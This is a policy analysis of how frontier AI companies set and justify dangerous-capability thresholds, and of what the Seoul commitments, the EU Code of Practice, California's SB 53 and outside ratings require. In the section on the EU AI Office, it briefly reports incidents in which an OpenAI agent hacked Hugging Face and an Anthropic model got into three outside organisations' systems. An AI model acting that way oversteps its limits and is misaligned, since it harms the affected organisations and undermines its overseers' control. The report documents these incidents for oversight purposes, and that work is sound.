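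Anthropic also avoids putting a number on the harm. By "catastrophic risk" it generally means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory figures, such as California's, in separate documents. This definition fits poorly with the threshold for known weapons. A graduate with an ordinary chemical agent might kill a great many people but would hardly destabilise global systems, so on a strict reading most chemical weapons wouldn't count. Anthropic presumably means something less severe by "catastrophic damages", but in that case the reader has no definition of the term.

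Anthropic explains why it gives so little detail. It says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety instead of completing a checklist. It admits that, as a result, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. This seems a fair reason for not fixing the tests years ahead, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold unexplained, since Anthropic presumably knows today why it chose graduates.

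Some of the missing reasons could appear in the Risk Reports that Anthropic has to publish every three to six months, which must include its criteria for choosing threat models and a description of each one. Anthropic's policy also has unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers. They must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a version of the report with almost nothing removed and publish their disagreements. But Anthropic only has to bring them in when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for a review, or when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out something important. The reviewers assess the Risk Report, not the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to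 the thresholds, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

Readers can find out who decides, but not who advised them. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its research threshold in July because of issues that had "come up in discussion", but the participants aren't named.

### Google DeepMind explains the locks but not the line

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum abilities a model needs to follow one of the main paths to severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind says it has developed scenarios for each kind of risk. The level depends on these scenarios, so anyone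 checking how it was derived would need to see them.

The framework does have a column for reasons, but they are reasons for the recommended security, meaning how well a company should protect a model's weights from theft. For weapons, Google DeepMind says that a leak could do great damage because some of these threats are so hard to defend against, but that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. It recommends a level a little above the second of the five defined by the research organisation RAND. It recommends the same level for cyberattacks. Governments might want to steal such a model, but automated defences could reduce the damage, so it judges that stricter security would hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. For a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends the fourth level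 despite the expense.

Each of these explanations is a few sentences long and consists of a worry, a consideration on the other side, and a decision. A security expert could disagree with any of them, for example by pointing out that a criminal gang might buy stolen weights from a government's hackers. Google DeepMind could have written a similar paragraph about why the weapons level starts at "low to medium resourced actors", and that wouldn't seem to need any hazardous detail.

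Google DeepMind deems the risk from any model below all of its capability levels acceptable, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. The position of the levels therefore in effect sets the company's risk tolerance. Since April, it has softened this a little with "tracked" levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm from weapons and from models that could evade oversight. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said that it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

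Google DeepMind says it involves internal and external experts "as needed" when a model gets close to a level, and that it may talk to governments. A footnote links to work by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the British government as part of the wider conversation behind the framework, but it doesn't name anyone who advised on a particular level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, and decisions about acceptable risk fall to an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

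### Meta starts from the outcome

Meta begins with a catastrophe and works backwards. It lists outcomes that it wants to prevent, then the threat scenarios that could be enough to produce each one. Finally it asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a scenario. METR reproduces the list for chemical and biological weapons, which has three outcomes:

- People with low or moderate skills get known weapons of medium impact. In one scenario, a small cell learns enough to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. In another, it can carry out difficult laboratory procedures consistently.
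- Highly skilled people get biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones, either by producing a known agent at scale or by making a lesser one worse.
- Highly skilled people with extensive resources develop a new kind of biological weapon faster than they otherwise could.

Meta says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these scenarios if it can't reduce the risk. It rates lesser degrees of help as "high" or "moderate". According to the Frontier Model Forum, the rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model, since anyone can modify a model whose weights are public.

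Meta's method is probably the easiest of the published methods to challenge, because Meta includes its scenarios. All five scenarios in METR's excerpt involve a cell or a group, so a critic could ask what Meta thinks about a lone attacker. A critic could also object to the word "uniquely", because Meta compares its models with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. That comparison determines how often Meta has to act, and it leaves the company open to risk creep.

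### The other companies

Microsoft rates model capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It says it describes these levels in words rather than numbers to stay flexible while people are still learning how to assess the risks. The levels depend on how much skill the attacker already has. A model is rated high if it gives "meaningful uplift" with a known weapon to someone with a science education, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

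xAI takes almost the opposite approach to Microsoft. METR found that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most other developers. In its own words, xAI's framework covers the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize" against malicious use and loss of control. Publishing a number makes it easier to check afterwards whether a company kept to it. But the number needs a reason as much as a word like "meaningful" does. Someone still has to say why a model that scores just below the cut-off couldn't help an attacker much, and "may" leaves xAI free to use some other measure.

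Amazon's threshold applies to a model that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. The person G42, an Emirati company, describes has only introductory biology experience. G42 calls its list of dangerous abilities an initial one and concedes that there is less research on the risks of AI tools that design biological molecules. Magic calls its levels "illustrative" and promises detailed tests, with input from "relevant experts", before it releases a frontier coding model. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, and so no rationale for them. Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware and illegal discrimination.

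### How the industry body describes the process

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in 2025. It found that their frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm is large, there is a plausible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or impossible to undo. These overlap heavily with OpenAI's five tests, which add only that the ability must be measurable. OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework helped inspire its tests.

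The Frontier Model Forum reported no standard figure among developers for the size of harm, though it gave tens of billions of dollars as an example. It also pointed to Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage. OpenAI's own figure of thousands of deaths is similar, but the figure of 50 deaths in its legal document is far lower.

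The members use threat modelling. Analysts may start with a feared event, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model could help cause it. Or they start with what a model can do and ask how people might misuse it. They then run forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and comparisons with older technologies. This is a plausible way to find a threshold, but the Forum doesn't say which company ran which exercise or what any of them found. It also acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about how likely the routes to harm are.

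The Forum also wrote that how much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a question for inclusive public discussion, and that developers' role is to be transparent about their thresholds and how they made their decisions. Few of its members have yet been that transparent about their decisions.

### Six versions of one threshold

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds for biological weapons and found "slight variations" on the idea that a model crosses the threshold when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological threat. This was the wording at the time, except that Google DeepMind's baseline comes from its 2026 text.

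| Company | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a non-expert | reliably produce and deploy a weapon | other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | people with a basic science background | obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | a low-resourced actor | become much more able to cause mass casualties | a world without generative AI |
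| Meta | small cells with low or moderate skills | succeed at complex chemical and biological work | existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft (Critical) | a low-skilled person | develop and deliver a known weapon | tools currently available |
| OpenAI | people with basic technical training | create a known threat | tools of 2021 |

The differences in the last column matter in practice. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a model with current tools, so their models could cross the threshold much later than OpenAI's. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question.

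Still, six companies settled on the same kind of attacker. There is good evidence that they talked to each other and to the same outsiders. The Forum based its account on discussions among its members and the wider biosafety community, which according to a footnote included unnamed academics, companies and governments. The same document refers to three publications that discuss similar ideas. There is also good evidence of borrowing. OpenAI credits Meta for its tests and Anthropic for the idea of its Capability and Safeguards Reports, and says its general approach draws on METR's original proposal. Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background" are so similar that one may well come from the other.

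The companies' thresholds for automated AI research differ, however, which suggests that they did not simply copy each other. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at about five times its 2024 speed. Anthropic's threshold requires the speed of progress to double, and Google DeepMind's lower level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a test for AI that could replace their researchers, but Anthropic would count a system that cost up to five times as much as the staff, while Google DeepMind requires roughly comparable costs. None of the three explains why it chose its figure or wording.

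My reading would be too generous if it stopped at "they talked".

The six companies' agreement would strongly support the threshold if each had studied the question and chosen novices separately, but it is closer to a single judgement if the choice came from one series of meetings. The published record fits the meetings better, because the borrowing is easier to document than any evidence for choosing novices. The companies could settle the matter by publishing the studies they relied on or saying that there weren't any.

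The table below sets out what the Forum's six members have published about their choices.

| Developer | Reason given | Consultation named | Risk tolerance stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A described risk for each threshold, and an early trigger for AI self-improvement | Academics and experts, unnamed; the Forum; the US government; the European Commission | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, with no probability |
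| Anthropic | Scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons; nothing comparable for known ones | Unnamed reviewers, for Risk Reports and not thresholds | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with no number |
| Google DeepMind | The minimum abilities needed to follow a main path to severe harm | Unnamed experts "as needed"; possibly governments | Any model below every level is acceptable |
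| Meta | Whether a model would uniquely enable a listed scenario | The Forum's discussions, participants unnamed | Development stops if Meta can't reduce a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Descriptions in words allow flexibility | The Forum's discussions, participants unnamed | Four levels described in words |
| Amazon | Abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | The Forum's discussions, participants unnamed | Safeguards must "appropriately mitigate" the risks |

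## What do voluntary commitments and laws require developers to explain?

All six companies in that table voluntarily promised in May 2024 to explain how they chose their thresholds. Since then, the Frontier Model Forum has published advice for its members, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for the most capable models. This section covers whether each of these requires a developer to publish its thresholds, give reasons for them and disclose whom it consulted, and what happens if the developer doesn't.

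### The promise in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul, companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

Under Commitment II, signatories will set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They should set these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They should also provide "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

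Under Commitment VIII, signatories will explain how outsiders help, "if at all", to judge the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and whether the signatories follow them. Outsiders here include academics, civil society groups, governments and ordinary members of the public.

Together these passages call for much of a full threshold rationale, and under commitment VII companies should normally publish it. A company can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government.

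The commitment uses "will" for setting out thresholds but only "should" for explaining them. A company could also explain "how" it decided by describing its procedure, such as a workshop with biologists followed by a vote, without giving any reason for the result. OpenAI, for example, uses 2021 as the baseline year for biological uplift. On a narrow reading, it has to describe only the process that produced the threshold, while on a broad reading it has to say why it chose 2021 and not 2023. The broad reading seems closer to the commitment's purpose, because nobody can judge a threshold from a description of the process alone, but the text doesn't settle which reading is right.

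OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have arguably kept the promise on the narrow reading, since each describes some method for setting its thresholds. Hardly any developer has kept it on the broad reading.

The phrase "if at all" in commitment VIII lets a company report that it consulted nobody, but the company must still address the subject. The commitment presumably also covers advice on thresholds, since a framework with badly placed thresholds is hardly adequate. OpenAI's list of adviser types (academics, industry bodies and governments) partly meets the commitment, but it doesn't explain how any of them took part.

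The voluntary commitments contain no penalty for signatories that ignore them and make nobody responsible for checking compliance. When METR looked in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, some signatories hadn't published a framework.

### The industry's advice to itself

In November 2024, six months after Seoul, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It says a framework "should provide a rationale for why these thresholds were chosen". This is clearer than the Seoul text, because a company can't explain why it chose a threshold just by describing a procedure.

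The Forum's advice on consultation is weaker. Companies should disclose "as appropriate" how they got input from outside experts or home governments when defining their thresholds, and should indicate "if applicable" how outsiders helped to develop the framework. A company that consulted nobody has to say so under the Seoul commitments, but under the Forum's advice it could treat the question as not applicable and omit it.

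The Forum called the brief a "preliminary consensus among member firms", so its members can't easily object that publishing a rationale is an unrealistic demand from outsiders. But the brief doesn't describe what a rationale should contain, so one vague sentence might satisfy it. As with the Seoul commitments, nobody enforces it.

### Europe: reasons for the regulator, a summary for the public

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risk, and they can show that they do so by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*,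 but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act some other way.

The Code's term for a capability threshold is a "systemic risk tier". A signatory normally has to define tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A threshold that depends on the word "meaningful" fits poorly with the requirement for measurable tiers, though a developer could argue that its test scores provide the measurement.

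The Code requires signatories to include in their framework "a description and justification" of the tiers and of any other criteria they use to decide which risks are acceptable. They must also justify how using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. To do this properly, a developer has to explain why the risk from models that fall just short of a tier is acceptable. OpenAI did not explain this in its notice about Astra.

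The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must still fix their criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. Companies also don't have to estimate risks in numbers. A company could rate the probability of a harm as "unlikely" and its impact as "high", and base its justification on those ratings. The European regulator could therefore receive a justification that complies with the Code but, unlike the ammonia document, doesn't give enough information to recalculate the threshold.

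Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The Code is more specific about what this justification should include than about what the justification for the tiers should include. The forecast also helps with judging the tiers, because a developer that picked a threshold because it didn't expect to reach it for two years would have to give the regulator that estimate.

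The Code's disclosure requirements on consultation are weak. A signatory has to describe whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders influences its decisions to go ahead with a model, but not whether outsiders influenced where it set its tiers. The Code mentions expert interviews and panels only as examples of how a company might gather information about a risk. However, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the regulator on request, so an official could probably find out who had advised on a biology threshold by asking.

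Signatories must give the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it. They must do so again after every update, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They submit the documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission says ensures confidentiality.

The public gets much less. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove passages that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets some minimum contents for the public summary of a model report but none for the public summary of a framework, so a company could leave out every reason for its thresholds.

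OpenAI may have told the AI Office why its biology threshold concerns novices and uses a 2021 baseline, but outsiders cannot know whether it did.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These fines are for breaking the Act, and the Code has none of its own. But a signatory that left out the justification for its tiers would weaken its evidence that it was complying with the Act.

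The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce it.

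The best-known requests concern the summer's security incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated these cases as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office sent the requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions were about security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all.

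In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. A spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

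The subjects that Virkkunen and the spokesperson listed do not include the choice of thresholds. The question about changes to risk assessment comes closest, because a company that moved a threshold after an incident would presumably have to mention it. A regulator with real powers now oversees the European duty to justify a threshold, but it has so far concentrated on agents that broke into other companies' computers. Those priorities are understandable, but they mean that nobody yet knows how detailed a "justification" must be for the AI Office to accept it.

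A wider weakness is that the regulator depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. A justification for a threshold would be even harder to check than a test score, because it depends partly on confidential conversations with experts.

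### California: a reason for the change, but not for the first choice

In September 2025, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became the first American law on the most capable AI models. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it.

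The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires a company to publish its approach to thresholds but not the thresholds themselves, though it could hardly explain its approach without describing them.

When a company makes a material modification to its framework, however, the statute requires it to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

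California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains the rules on frameworks, does not seem to require a company to justify its initial thresholds. The word "justification" appears only twice in the section, once for modifications and once for redactions, and neither use covers a framework's original contents.

However, a bare list of thresholds doesn't describe an "approach" to defining them, so the Attorney General could argue that a framework that doesn't explain the company's method breaks the law. That argument seems sound, but it would only get the public a description of the method. A company could probably comply by writing "We define our thresholds through threat modelling and consultation with experts", which would fit almost any threshold.

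The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written shortly before the bill became law, calls the bill "very light-touch". It says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) similarly found that the law leaves standards and methods to the company but holds it to whatever it writes down.

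OpenAI, for example, can keep 2021 as its baseline year indefinitely without explaining why. If it switched to 2025, a more lenient baseline, the change would surely be material, and OpenAI would have to publish a justification within 30 days. A company that used 2025 from the start would have the same lenient threshold but would not have to explain it.

This gives a company some reason to start with vague wording. If a threshold depends on "meaningful" help, the company can quietly change what it counts as meaningful without editing the text. The statute also doesn't define a "material" modification, so the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. The statute sets no standard for the justification either, so it could be a single sentence.

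Another clause, which might eventually help, requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which claims a preliminary consensus among the Forum's members, recommends giving a rationale for thresholds. An official could reasonably ask a company how it had dealt with that recommendation. The company could consider the advice and decide against it, but it would then have to say so.

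The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise to what extent outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to disclose who, if anyone, advised it on where to set a threshold.

The maximum penalty under the California law is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it, through a civil lawsuit. For the smallest company covered, with revenue of just over $500 million, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European limit of 3% of turnover would be about $15 million for the same company. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the California bill had a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but the sponsors dropped both to address opponents' concerns. Without the audits,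 the law does not assign anyone outside a company to review the reasons it leaves unpublished.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban makes a company's published reasons for a threshold more trustworthy. It may also discourage companies from publishing their reasons, since a detailed explanation contains more claims that the Attorney General could challenge, and it is apparently legal not to explain the first choice of a threshold.

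Some of this may become clearer as officials put the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, describes California as starting to implement the law and lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the undecided questions. The annual reports that the statute requires from 2027 will cover safety incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions, but not the quality of the frameworks. Outsiders would therefore learn of a penalty for a missing explanation mainly from a court filing.

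### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared the California law with the New York bill while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. Both required safety frameworks or protocols. The California law was more detailed about what companies had to disclose, while the New York bill had tougher penalties, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

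The New York bill also banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a test that SB 53 lacks. A ban like this could indirectly force a company to explain its threshold. If a model just below the threshold helped to cause a disaster, the company would have to persuade a court that the risk had been reasonable, which would be hard without explaining why it set the threshold where it did. But the explanation would come after the harm, and only if someone sued.

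These may not be the final terms, because Governor Kathy Hochul had until 1 January 2026 to sign the bill, veto it or negotiate changes. Ziosi and colleagues count New York and Illinois as states with similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, which suggests that the New York law ended up closer to California's. If its clause on thresholds is also similar, neither New York nor California requires a company to justify its initial thresholds.

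### The four questions, instrument by instrument

| Instrument | Must the threshold be public? | Must the developer give reasons? | Must it disclose consultation? | What if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | It "should" explain how it decided | Yes, even if it consulted nobody | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum brief (2024) | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice: why it chose the threshold | "As appropriate" | No penalty |
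| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Only in summary, and only where necessary | Yes, to the AI Office; the public summary can omit them | For decisions to proceed with a model, not for setting tiers | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on market access |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In effect, yes | For material changes, within 30 days; apparently not for the first choice | For assessments of models and safeguards, not for thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation |
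| New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in autumn 2025 | A safety protocol was mandatory | No such duty in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison | No such duty in the same comparison | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million |
| Illinois law | Yes, if it follows SB 53 | For changes only, if it follows SB 53 | Not for thresholds, if it follows SB 53 | Depends on how closely it follows SB 53 |

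## How do outside ratings score thresholds that come without reasons?

American law doesn't seem to require a company to justify the thresholds it first chooses, and the justifications that companies send to the European regulator can stay confidential. Much of the pressure to explain thresholds publicly therefore has to come from the several outside groups that publish ratings of companies' frameworks. These groups usually give little or no credit for a threshold without reasons, but reasons make up a small part of the total score, so a company that omits them loses only a few points.

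### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, the nonprofit that proposed deriving thresholds from a risk tolerance, has produced the most detailed rating. It released its study of the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Its researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations from the companies' texts, so companies can look up the reasons for their scores.

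The criteria cover four subjects, each worth a quarter of the total: how a company identifies risks, how it sets a risk tolerance and turns it into thresholds, what safeguards it promises, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps. The researchers scored "we may" lower than "we will".

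Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods, and it concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

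SaferAI scored only the frameworks. Its first round of ratings, in October 2024, had covered everything a company published, but that favoured large companies that publish a lot, and a research paper may describe something a company did only once. The narrower scope makes sense, but it gives companies no credit for reasons they publish elsewhere. For example, OpenAI explains the cut-off on its protein test in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, so that explanation wouldn't count under this method.

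### Marks for giving reasons

None of the 65 criteria simply asks why a capability threshold sits where it does. Four of them come close.

| What the company has to do | Share of the total score | Highest score | Companies on 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify leaving out a type of risk | 5% | OpenAI, 50% | 5 |
| Show that each pair of ability threshold and safeguard threshold keeps risk within its tolerance | 3.25% | Google DeepMind, 50% | 1 |
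| Seek input on its risk tolerance from the public or regulators | 0.875% | Google DeepMind, 10% | 11 |
| Justify accepting more risk than other industries do | 0.875% | nobody above 0% | 12 |

A company can earn full marks for exclusions without explaining them if it covers all the main risks in the research literature. Otherwise, it must support each omission with scientific evidence, threat modelling that outsiders can inspect, or the approval of named experts. OpenAI got 50% for publishing the five tests that an area of ability must pass. SaferAI criticised OpenAI for not explaining why the excluded areas fail those tests, which seems a little harsh, since OpenAI does give reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons and political manipulation.

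Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves without human control, because it considers studies of the likelihood of such harm too immature. That is a weak argument, because a lack of good studies doesn't make a risk small. SaferAI gave it 10% and gave the five companies that offered no argument 0%, a difference worth half a point out of 100.

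The criterion on pairs of thresholds comes closest to scoring a threshold rationale. For full marks, a company has to argue from its threat models that its safeguards are strong enough at each level of ability, and say how confident it is. It can't defend the result by pointing to what rivals accept. Google DeepMind earned 50%, mainly for short explanations of its security levels, but those explanations don't cover its capability levels.

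Even 50% looks generous for Google DeepMind's case that risk stays below its tolerance, because SaferAI gave the company only 4% for defining that tolerance. The study also lists this justification as a gap across the industry, with no company attempting it. The inconsistency probably arises because the researchers scored each criterion separately.

SaferAI rates companies' consultation on whether they have an organised way to get the public's views on the risk tolerance, and on whether they set conditions under which they must consult regulators. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums inform its capability levels. The other eleven companies scored 0%.

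All twelve companies also scored zero for justifying risk above the level that industries such as nuclear power accept. This is partly because no company scored above 10% for attaching a probability to the harm it will tolerate. Without a probability, nobody can tell whether a company accepts more risk than an airline does.

SaferAI gives companies credit for naming the experts who worked on their threat models. It has no criterion for the alternatives a company rejected or for dissent among its advisers, so publishing these parts of a rationale would not directly raise a company's score.

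### What silence costs

SaferAI published the weight of every criterion, so anyone can work out how much each one adds to the total. The criterion on pairs of thresholds counts for 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of its subject, and the subject is a quarter of the whole:

25% × 65% × 20% = 3.25%

The same calculation for the other three criteria gives the shares in the table, and the four add up to 10% of the total. Deciding which criteria count as "reasons" takes some judgement. The share falls to 5% without the criterion on exclusions, which is about the choice of dangers and not the level of a threshold. It rises to 18.8% with three more criteria, on publishing threat models, describing how the company built them, and having outsiders validate them.

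So a company that explained nothing could in theory still score 90%, or about 81% on the widest count. The next table, calculated from SaferAI's scores, shows how many of the 10 points each company earned.

| Company | Points for reasons (out of 10) | Total score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 3.3 | 33 |
| G42 | 2.1 | 24 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.2 | 20 |
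| Microsoft | 0.3 | 18 |
| Amazon | 0.8 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.3 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 1.3 | 16 |
| Magic | 0.3 | 11 |
| Naver | 0.3 | 10 |
| Cohere | 0.5 | 8 |

Anthropic has the highest total but ranks fourth on reasons. Its lead comes mostly from its promised safeguards and its governance. If OpenAI deleted every reason that earned it marks under the four criteria, its score would fall from 33% to about 30% and it would still be second, well ahead of G42. On the wider count, its score would fall to about 28% and it would still be second.

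The penalty for not giving reasons is therefore small, especially compared with other items. A board committee that oversees risk can earn up to 2.5 points, while consulting the public about the risk tolerance and justifying it against aviation or nuclear power would together earn at most 1.75. SaferAI also gives credit for numbers without reasons. OpenAI stood out on numerical thresholds partly because of the unexplained speed-up that defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement.

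But the potential gain is fairly large, because everyone's scores are so low. The median company earned about 1 of the 10 points. A company with the median total of 18% that earned all 10 would rise to about 27% and overtake G42, which is in third place. SaferAI suggests that companies do badly on setting tolerances and thresholds partly because the methods may not exist yet, whereas boards and audits are well established elsewhere. That may be true of proving that a pair of thresholds keeps risk within a limit, but it doesn't excuse the zeros for consultation, since asking the public or a regulator for a view requires no new methods.

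### Ratings with a wider scope

The best-known general rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts award letter grades, and the institute averages them. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within an area, so nobody can repeat the calculation above to find exactly how much a missing reason lowers a company's grade.

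A better grade for its framework could have raised OpenAI's overall grade by at most one step, from C to C+. OpenAI got a C+ for its framework, which is 2.3 on the American scale, where an A is 4.0. Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, so an A would have added 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.28, raising the score from 2.28 to 2.56. An A would have required near-perfect marks for everything in the framework, including safeguards and governance.

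The institute's four indicators on frameworks follow SaferAI's structure. The one closest to thresholds assesses whether a company turns an abstract risk tolerance into "concrete, measurable thresholds" that trigger specific responses. A company could do that with a number it never explained. The institute also advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to levels of risk, and Anthropic to replace thresholds stated in words with numerical ones. Its main recommendations don't include explaining how a company chose a threshold or whom it consulted, though tying a threshold to a stated level of risk would reveal some of the reasoning.

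Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral haven't published a safety framework, yet their grades in that category differ. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation, not leadership of their own. That could explain the D- grades, but then DeepSeek's F is odd, because it operates under the same regulation.

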